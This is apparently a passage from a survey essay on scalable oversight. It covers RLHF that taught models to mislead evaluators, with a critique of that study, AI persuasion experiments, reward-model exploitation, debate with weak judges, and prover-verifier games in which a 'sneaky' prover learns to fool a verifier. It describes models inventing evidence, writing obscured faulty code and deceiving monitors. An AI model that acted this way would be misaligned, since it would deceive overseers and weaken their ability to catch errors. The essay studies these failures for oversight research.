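| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as a case study, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

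The trained story model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more believable evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. A detector that reads a model's activations had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to insert flaws, but it did little better than chance here. This may be because a model can produce a convincing error without representing it as an error.

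### A challenge to the experiment

The 2024 results became a standard example of training that unintentionally teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training setup had left out information the models needed (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

- The reward models for the story task saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but had no means of checking it.
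- The story model saw only a short opening portion during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of these excerpts did not contain enough to settle the question.
- Roughly a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on the length of the programs may have encouraged dense code.

A model that can't read the story can't raise its accuracy, p, so it can gain approval only by raising f. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward. With a setup close to the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. With a newer model, the full story and some smaller changes, the reward rose and accuracy increased from 49% to 72%.

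They then removed the restored text but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This complicates their statement that missing information entirely explains the pattern, because their other changes were enough to remove it. The reruns do show the result is fragile, and that a model with access to the story can gain a great deal by being right.

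According to the critique, the 2024 team considers the limited information a realistic part of the design, since hurried evaluators can't read long documents either. That is true of some human oversight, but the 2024 paper never mentions the truncation and presents the setup as ordinary practice. A developer would normally try to give a model the text it is supposed to answer questions about.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and mention that this has already happened in production systems trained on users' feedback. The human verdicts therefore remain good evidence that people with the story in front of them accept some wrong answers much more readily than others, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models produce such answers.

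Later theory addresses the mechanism more than its frequency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data tilts the reward, which then makes the model's behavior drift. Selection can produce sycophancy, which is uncritical agreement with the user, without any plan to flatter. *The Policy Cliff* argues that a flawed reward can make a model switch abruptly to a qualitatively different style. Its case study of persuasive style is the 2024 experiment, so it adds no independent evidence about people.

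### AI against debaters and canvassers

Overseers need to be open to persuasion, because an overseer who ignored every argument would gain nothing from an accurate critique. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But overseers who can't check the reasons they are given may be unable to tell false ones from true ones.

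Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how strongly AI systems can persuade people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

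AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly recruited laypeople and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. Its lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 4.6 points over elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

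The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. These are correlations, but they suggest that an overseer who reads quickly and checks nothing would be bad at catching false claims.

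The results of a field experiment on everyday use are much less alarming. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

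Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies. These findings are less reassuring for overseers, because their job includes reading the AI's case, whereas ordinary users can change the subject or close the window.

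### Political opinions and factual checks

The size of the political effects in these studies can't be used to estimate how many wrong answers an AI system could get past a reviewer. Policy questions often have no agreed answer, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, and participants had no particular duty to doubt what they read. A code reviewer should be harder to mislead, because they can run the program, look up a quotation or ask a colleague, and should reject an argument that contradicts a test result.

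Judging a conspiracy theory is closer to checking facts, because evidence bears on whether the theory is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The AI could substantially raise or lower average belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it.

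Other results were more encouraging. Large changes in belief came more often from arguments against the conspiracies than from arguments for them, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But these remedies require a system that follows the instruction and someone who knows which claims were false, and an overseer of superhuman work may have neither.

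A label can also outlast the persuasion that produced it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But if a reviewer approves an answer right after reading an argument, the label enters the training data at once and stays there even if the reviewer later has doubts, unless someone goes back to check.

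Even modest persuasion could matter on hard items. Suppose an overseer reads 100 wrong answers, estimates the probability that each is right, and accepts those above 50%. If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the overseer accepts 50 answers. If the student's arguments raise every estimate by 12 points, the overseer accepts 12 more, all of them answers the overseer was already unsure about. The student can increase the number of these errors by writing more persuasive arguments.

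### Warning the overseer

Unlike a static labeler, a person can be on guard against persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive purpose, and others saw a card that also quoted its instructions. The chatbot behaved identically in every group, but disclosure reduced persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a warning before the conversation helped protect people.

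But a warning can make people harder to persuade without improving their judgment. The evaluator in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 85% of polished wrong ones. If a warning lowers both figures by ten points, the evaluator rejects more errors but also more correct answers, and overall accuracy stays at 52.5%. A warning improves oversight only if it increases people's suspicion of wrong answers more than of right ones, probably by leading them to check something.

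People may also need encouragement to argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued less and were more persuaded. Participants in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade, which may make arguing with it seem pointless.

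Overseers know they are dealing with an AI, so this tendency could work against them. Some participants in the sandwiching and question-answering trials cross-examined the system, and training overseers to do the same seems a more promising defense than telling them to be skeptical.

### When the frozen model becomes the target

The student cannot persuade a labeler that finishes its work before training begins, but a reward model trained on those labels can still be exploited. In full RLHF, reinforcement learning trains another model, usually called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stays a fixed function r(x), but the policy now produces x, so training can steer the policy toward answers that r scores too highly.

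High accuracy on a test set gives limited protection against flaws in a labeler's scoring. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but triggers a flaw that earns it the highest possible score. If a developer generates n independent answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one answer triggers the flaw, and so wins, is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Answers generated | Chance that a flawed answer wins |
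|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Reinforcement learning searches differently but creates similar pressure. The flaw would barely affect the reward model's PGR, which measures performance on ordinary test items, but it could dominate the behavior of a policy trained against that reward model.

Burns and colleagues treated accuracy as the goal in their reward-modeling experiments and left testing optimization against the learned model to future work. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike called robustness to optimization an important question that the team had not yet studied. Several of his proposals would use a weak-to-strong reward model to train other systems, so a high PGR would not be enough to show that those proposals work.

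The reruns by Chandna and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Their reward model learned from human preferences rather than a small model's labels, but it was frozen while the policy trained against it. This training made the policy slightly less accurate in one setup and much more accurate in another, so a frozen reward model doesn't always lead to exploitation. The experiments by Ye and colleagues are closer to the weak-to-strong case, because a larger model could adapt to mistakes in a small model's comparisons.

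A frozen reward model that scores each answer separately also can't detect or respond to patterns across answers. In the reruns that followed the original setup, the trained policy chose the same option, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. A person who saw 20 of those answers in a row might well notice and change how they judged the rest. But people don't always check for such patterns. The 2024 team didn't know that the starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time until the critics examined it.

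Exploits learned against a frozen judge can also work on people. Wen and colleagues trained the programming model against two fixed tests per problem, and some of its faulty programs passed tests that students wrote later. The fixed tests were similar enough to the ones students tended to write that some errors passed both. A frozen model could therefore represent part of a human's vulnerability to persuasion if researchers optimize against it and choose one with similar blind spots.

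Researchers could check the second condition by showing people and a small model the same wrong answers, some plain and some polished. The evaluators in the general-reward story experiment accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterward. If a small model's acceptance rate on the same answers rose from 47% to only 50%, it would understate how easily people are misled, while a rise to 90% would overstate it. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues can't provide this comparison because all their listeners were people. Language models that judge arguments also sometimes follow a mistaken critic, but a model could be as easy to mislead as a person and still be misled by different answers.

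## Weak models that take part in oversight

Researchers can use a weak model in place of the human and still let it read arguments, ask questions or train further on its own mistakes. Its verdicts then depend on the AI's contribution a or on the history h, as a person's do, though not necessarily in the same way.

### Sandwiching without people

Sandwiching experiments are slow because they need human participants. In 2022 Samuel Bowman estimated that a trial large enough to give clear results usually takes several weeks to set up. Bowman proposed a quicker version called artificial sandwiching, in which a second language model takes the place of the non-expert participant. Once the basic arrangement works, researchers can test a new oversight strategy in a few hours and save human trials for the most promising strategies.

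The model that plays the non-expert needs some handicap. It could be a small model that judges a debate about exam questions between two larger models, or a model that can only read short texts and has to question another model about a long one.

The main difficulty is that the two models may have no reason to disagree except about facts. Suppose the weak model can answer 60 of 100 questions, the strong one can answer 85, and both try to be right. The weak model usually does best by copying the strong one, and so does no oversight. If the strong model deliberately gives wrong answers to 30 of the 85 questions it could answer, copying yields only 55 correct answers, and the weak model needs a way to tell good advice from bad.

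Debate creates this conflict by having one debater argue for a wrong answer. For other oversight methods, researchers have to add the misalignment. A reader of Bowman's proposal suggested doing this in chess, where a strong program would advise a weaker one and sometimes recommend moves that look harmless to a weak player but lose the game. Researchers could then vary how often the strong program misleads and see when the weaker one stops benefiting from the advice. Giving bad advice at random would be a poor substitute for deception, though, because a deceptive adviser can choose when to mislead.

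Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes a harsher test in case the strongest models are scheming, meaning secretly working against their overseers. One team designs an oversight method, and a second team prepares copies of the strong model that try to undermine it. The method passes if it still performs well with these copies. Radhakrishnan thinks this is probably too strict for many weak-to-strong techniques, because the second team may alter a model's internal workings in ways that a scheming model could not. A model supervisor suits this test because the teams may need hundreds of rounds, more than any group of people would sit through.

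### How weak is too weak

A supervisor the size of GPT-2 cannot follow a debate, so reading one does not help it supervise. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) describes this capability floor with a simple curve. The curve relates a model's general capability, g, to its skill at one oversight task, E(g), with both measured in Elo, the rating scale used in chess.

- If g ≤ g₁, then E(g) = E₁. The model can't do the task, and a slightly better model can't do it either.
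- If g₁ < g < g₂, then E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁). Extra capability now improves oversight at the rate α.
- If g ≥ g₂, then E(g) = E₂. The model already does the task as well as anyone can.

They first checked the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. Language models wrote programs to play the game. As predicted, the programs' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general capability, and leveled off once models found the winning strategy.

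In debates over questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general capability while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant. On BoolQ's reading questions, both were mostly flat. The capability floor for judges therefore depends on the task, and one successful debate experiment doesn't show that the same judge could oversee a different task.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an early large test of model judges, found a minimum level of capability that a judge needs for debate to help. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models were each tested as the judge. The table compares debate with a judge that answers alone, on questions where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

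| Judge | Effect of debate on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. These models are now old, and the exact threshold has no lasting importance. The lasting finding is that debate doesn't help a judge that is too weak to use the arguments, or one that doesn't need them because it is as strong as the debaters.

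Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges could have done better with practice. Developers usually train models to answer questions and seldom to weigh two opposing arguments, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar even to a model that knows the subject. Jurors and editors do this routinely. Untrained model judges could therefore make debate look less effective than it would be with people.

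The minimum capability needed to take part in oversight also limits the gap between supervisor and student. A supervisor that reads arguments must be much larger than one that only outputs labels, and the student must be larger still. Experiments with interaction have therefore used narrower gaps, although people may one day have to oversee systems far more capable than themselves. As small models improve, more of them will reach the minimum, and researchers will be able to widen the gap.

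### Adding debate to the weak-to-strong pipeline

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li tested whether debate could produce a better weak supervisor. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, having ruled out GPT-2 models as too weak. Their procedure adds one stage to the standard pipeline.

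1. Two copies of the 14-billion-parameter model debate each item for three turns. One argues that the proposed answer is correct and the other that it is incorrect.
2. The researchers add the transcript to the item and fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on these longer inputs, with correct labels.
3. They train four such supervisors, each on a different set of debates, and average the four predictions to get one weak label per item.
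4. They fine-tune the 14-billion-parameter student on those labels.

The labels are still fixed before the student's training begins, but they now depend on a as well as x, because the supervisor reads arguments from the same pretrained model that will become the student. The experiment therefore represents a person who asks the AI for help and then labels a dataset.

Lang and colleagues report that performance gap recovered (PGR) on SciQ rose from 41.2% with Burns and colleagues' confidence term to 76.5% with debate. The gain in accuracy, in percentage points, was much smaller.

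| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, ordinary weak labels | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, ordinary weak labels and confidence term | 91.4 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 49.5 |
| Student, one supervisor with debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, four supervisors sharing one set of debates | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
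| Student, four supervisors with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Student, correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

On SciQ, the supervisor and the strong ceiling are only 3.4 points of accuracy apart, so each point of accuracy adds 29 points of PGR. The increase in PGR from 41.2% to 76.5% corresponds to 12 more correct answers per 1,000. On AnthropicHH, which contains human preferences between chatbot responses, even the ceiling model is barely more accurate than chance. A PGR of 70% there means the student recovered most of a difference that may be little more than noise.

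Compared with ordinary weak labels, debate with a single supervisor raised the student's accuracy by only 0.2 points on three datasets and not at all on AnthropicHH. Most of the method's improvement came from averaging four supervisors that had read different debates. Lang and colleagues suggest that one small model may be unable to make full use of a long transcript, which would mean the 7-billion-parameter supervisor is barely capable enough to benefit from debate.

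The gain from averaging may not depend on the debates, since any four varied supervisors might have done better than one. The study didn't test an ensemble of supervisors without AI help. It did test versions in which a single model argued for a randomly assigned answer or against the supervisor's first choice, and students in those versions did about as well as with ordinary labels. If these versions also used four supervisors, the study's default, varied text alone can't explain the gain from debate. Debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy, apparently because the debaters themselves handled the longer transcripts poorly.

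It is also unclear whether debate improved the supervisor's labels or how well the student learned from them, because the PGR calculation uses the accuracy of the supervisor without debate. If the debate-assisted supervisors labeled SciQ items with 92% accuracy, the student's 92.6% would be a gain of 0.6 out of a possible 1.4 points, or a PGR of 43%. The paper doesn't give the assisted supervisors' accuracy, so its PGR of 76.5% can't be compared directly with results from the standard pipeline.

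These supervisors learned to read debates from thousands of transcripts paired with the correct answers, an advantage a human overseer would lack. People could also practice on questions with known answers, but they would then have to trust that the same cues work on questions nobody can check.

### When a critic helps a model judge

Larger and newer models make better judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added three pairs on mathematics. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A copy of the same model, the critic, then agrees or disagrees with the solution and explains why. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the critic's statement, and decides whether the solution is correct.

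The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. For each kind of solution, precision P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall R is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0 on incorrect solutions, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5.

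| Problems | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and author's defense | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
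| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues compare full debate with open consultancy, the column with the author's defense. By that standard, debate helped in five of the eight cases. It did not help with the smaller Qwen pair on code or math, or with gpt-oss on code.

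Debate does less well when compared with a judge who sees only the solution. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 on math without any arguments. The author's defense lowered its score to 0.682, and full debate only brought it back to 0.746. The smaller Qwen judge did worse on math with full debate than with no arguments. Debate clearly beat showing the judge only the solution in four cases, all with the more capable pairs.

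For debate to help, the judge has to gain something from the critic that it couldn't work out alone. Elasky and colleagues therefore propose two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarizing it. On code, the gpt-oss critic was no better than its judge at judging solutions. The judge also did its own verification less often when a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

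Both conditions held in all the successful code and logic pairs and failed in both unsuccessful ones, so the study can't show which matters more. A further test is evidence that the first condition matters. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 122-billion-parameter one, debate's lead over consultancy on code fell from 0.140 to 0.033. The score with debate hardly changed, but the stronger judge gained less from the critic. The measured benefit of debate depends heavily on which model stands in for the human, so we shouldn't assume people would get the same benefit without measuring how well they judge the same solutions unaided.

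Even the successful judges were vulnerable to the critic's mistakes. On code, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's success probably comes from the critic's ability, with the judge largely rubber-stamping the critic's view.

That description is slightly too harsh. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, whereas this judge overruled a mistaken critic almost half the time. But it also overruled a correct critic in about an eighth of cases. If the critic were right about 85 of 100 solutions, and the judge's verdicts were right at these rates, the judge would get about 74 + 7 = 81 right, fewer than the 85 it would get by copying the critic. The questions that mislead a critic are probably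 harder for the judge too, so some of the drop in recall might have happened without any misleading argument.

A critic can mislead by mistake, and so can an adviser that chooses its own answer. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, weak judges were about equally convinced by a consultant whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more wrong choices but also rejected some right ones. Model judges tend to follow a mistaken adviser, as people did in earlier trials, but these experiments did not test whether both accept the same mistakes.

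### More rounds and more skepticism

Almost all of the benefit in the 2026 experiments came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful code and logic pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. Researchers who need only one verdict per solution can leave out the rebuttals to save compute.

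This is a disappointing result for the theory of debate, which relies on repeated exchanges to narrow a dispute. The problems may have been too small to need narrowing, since a single failing input is enough to refute a program. The models also had no training in debate and may have been unable to use the additional rounds well. Human judges who can ask for clarification might benefit more from extra rounds.

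Encouraging the judge to reason more gave mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found that having the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy, perhaps because the weak judge's reasoning displaced the debaters' better arguments. Elasky and colleagues originally told their judges to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to trace an example through the program. In a sample of cases where rebuttals had changed the verdict, the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes.

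Removing these instructions raised the consultancy score for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 0.692 to 0.774 and left debate almost unchanged. Debate's lead over consultancy on code shrank from 0.140 to 0.073, and the researchers treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate. Extra effort hurts a judge that makes mistakes while checking. A human reviewer would normally run the program instead of tracing it by hand, so these failures are weak evidence of what an hour of human effort would achieve.

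### Two objections to the 2026 results

One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, argued that macro-F1 could favor debate unfairly. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while a judge who accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more agreeable, so it might score lower than debate for that reason alone.

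Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy has the opposite bias in their setting. The proposers were usually right, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. In the Opus experiment, a judge that always agreed would have had an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

They also calculated how much of debate's lead could come from a change in how often the judge says "correct". For the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges with the observed acceptance rates would differ by about 0.01, against an actual lead of 0.14. They then used Youden's J, which is

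J = share of correct solutions accepted + share of incorrect solutions rejected − 1

and equals 0 on average for any judge who guesses, however often that judge accepts. Debate's advantage remained statistically significant in all five successful cases.

This answers the objection that debate's lead is an artifact, but the choice of metric affects how large the benefit looks. For the larger Qwen pair on math, debate beat consultancy by 0.155 in macro-F1 but by only 2.5 percentage points in accuracy. Macro-F1 is the better guide if the main danger is accepting wrong solutions, but a developer needs accuracy to estimate how many labels will be wrong.

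The same commenter objected that the method isn't adversarial debate and looks more like a grader with extra steps. The critic is free to agree with the proposer, and neither has an incentive to deceive. The researchers accept this description. They chose the format because it allows a fair comparison with a consultant that also picks its own answer, and they plan to train models in both cooperative and competitive versions.

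This second objection remains unanswered. The experiments show that a weak judge can learn something from a well-meaning critic, which is useful for labeling data. They don't show how the judge would fare after the proposer had trained for thousands of rounds to win its approval. Since the critic, proposer and judge come from the same model family in every pair, the critic may also overlook the same mistakes as the judge. A human judge would have different blind spots and might catch errors that all three models miss.

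### A verifier that learns from its mistakes

A model supervisor can also change over time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of the game has two stages.

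1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers. From the second round on, the examples include solutions from earlier versions of the prover.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

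A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next. The verifier starts each round from the same initial state, so it doesn't build on its previous skills, but its training data includes more of its past failures. This resembles the retrained supervisor suggested earlier as a model of human learning. The main difference is that the researchers tell the verifier which training solutions are wrong, whereas a human overseer would discover only some of the mistakes.

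The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training separate attackers against them and counting the training steps each attacker needed to succeed. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack for the full 8,000 steps allowed. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds. Resistance to a limited set of attackers doesn't prove that nothing can fool the verifier, but a static labeler can't become more resistant at all.

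A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and the prover learned to write rambling nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suggest that a prover can predict a similar model's mistakes too easily, though they don't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

Overseers that learn from their mistakes can also learn the wrong cues. In the first round, the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. A verifier could then score well by recognizing the style without checking any arithmetic. By the last round, the classifier was close to guessing, so the verifier had to look for actual errors. Human reviewers can learn the same shortcut if all the planted mistakes they practice on look alike.

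### Testing the result on people

Kirchner and colleagues then asked whether solutions written for a small model were easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they made 15,983 judgments in total.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions hard to follow. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking them as when checking solutions from the less optimized model. When the verifier took part in training, people's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds and ended about where it had been before training. The prover itself gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone.

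The lost half is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another, called a translator, rewrite the fixed solution in a form that a weaker model can check. In the authors' assessment, this made solutions easier to read without reducing accuracy, but they left a human evaluation to future work.

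The 2024 result is good evidence that a small model can represent something about human readers, because the prover never trained on the contractors' judgments. But the match may be limited to hurried readers. The contractors had less than a minute per solution, never learned whether they had been right, and worked for at most four hours, a limit meant to prevent learning and fatigue. These conditions keep the experiment clean, but they also remove most of what distinguishes an adaptive overseer from a static labeler.

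The evidence that the same solutions mislead both people and the verifier is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten people judged the sneaky prover's solutions, and their accuracy fell over successive rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline. Repeating the pilot with the solutions in random order would directly test whether a small model can stand in for a person who is being misled.

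### Which abilities the experiments represent

Model judges usually follow strategies written into a prompt. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' human trial devised their own ways of questioning the assistant as they worked, which a score for a fixed protocol can't measure. The table therefore rates what each kind of experiment has included so far, not what a better design could add. The human column refers to experiments with human participants, which often restrict people's abilities too.

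| Ability or weakness | Static labeler | Model judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort | Not represented | Partly: it can reason before a verdict, with mixed results | Represented |
| Tools | Not represented | Partly: some judges could check quotations | Represented |
| AI help | Not represented | Represented | Represented |
| Choice of items | Not represented | Partly: it can question a consultant but not pick the item | Partly: people choose which claims to check but rarely the item |
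| Learning | Not represented | Partly: retraining relies on known answers | Partly: some trials give feedback and others prevent learning |
| Being persuaded | Partly: only when another model trains against its fixed scores | Partly: wrong critics mislead it, perhaps on different items than people | Represented |

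## Whether frozen labelers make oversight look too hard or too easy

Most human overseers can look things up, ask for help and learn from their mistakes, but a frozen small model can't do any of these. Experiments that use such a model in place of a human therefore seem bound to make oversight look harder than it is. This argument has five premises.

1. Without help, the overseer judges items as accurately as the static labeler.
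2. The overseer can also spend more time, use tools, consult an AI system, choose what to check and learn from feedback.
3. The overseer can decline any of these options, or try one and then return to the original verdict.
4. The overseer knows when the original verdict is the better one.
5. More accurate labels produce a better student.

If all five hold, the static labeler is a pessimistic proxy, because people with extra options would supply labels at least as accurate and the student would be at least as good. The argument assumes that overseers can discard unwanted information without any loss, which economists call free disposal.

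### An ideal overseer

A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell supports the argument for an ideal overseer. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of information is better than another for every decision. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) extended the results to sources with infinitely many outcomes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three conditions on a pair of sources, σ and σ′, that always hold or fail together.

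- σ′ is a noisy version of σ, meaning that someone who sees only σ could produce σ′ by a random process.
- Every decision strategy that is possible with σ′ is also possible with σ.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with σ as with σ′, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever their mistakes cost.

An ideal overseer can't do worse by reading an AI system's critique of a program, because the overseer could discard the critique and judge the program alone.

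Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and a reviewer who judges 70% of them correctly has an AI adviser whose mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the reviewer should adopt its verdict whenever they disagree, and will score 80%. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, the reviewer should ignore it and score 70%. Even an adviser that is right only 10% of the time is useful, because reversing its verdicts gives 90%.

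In all these cases, the reviewer knows how reliable the adviser is. A reviewer who believes an adviser is right 80% of the time, when it is right only 50% of the time, will follow it, and the reviewer's accuracy will drop from 70% to 50%. A good track record doesn't remove this risk, because an adviser could be right about everything the reviewer can check and wrong about much of the rest.

### When help lowers accuracy

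Real overseers often misjudge their sources. The result in Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, shows exactly when this can make information harmful. They consider someone who turns a belief b into an action by a fixed rule, and write r(b) for the average loss that results. More information never hurts such a person if and only if r is concave, which means that

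r(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂) ≥ λr(b₁) + (1 − λ)r(b₂)

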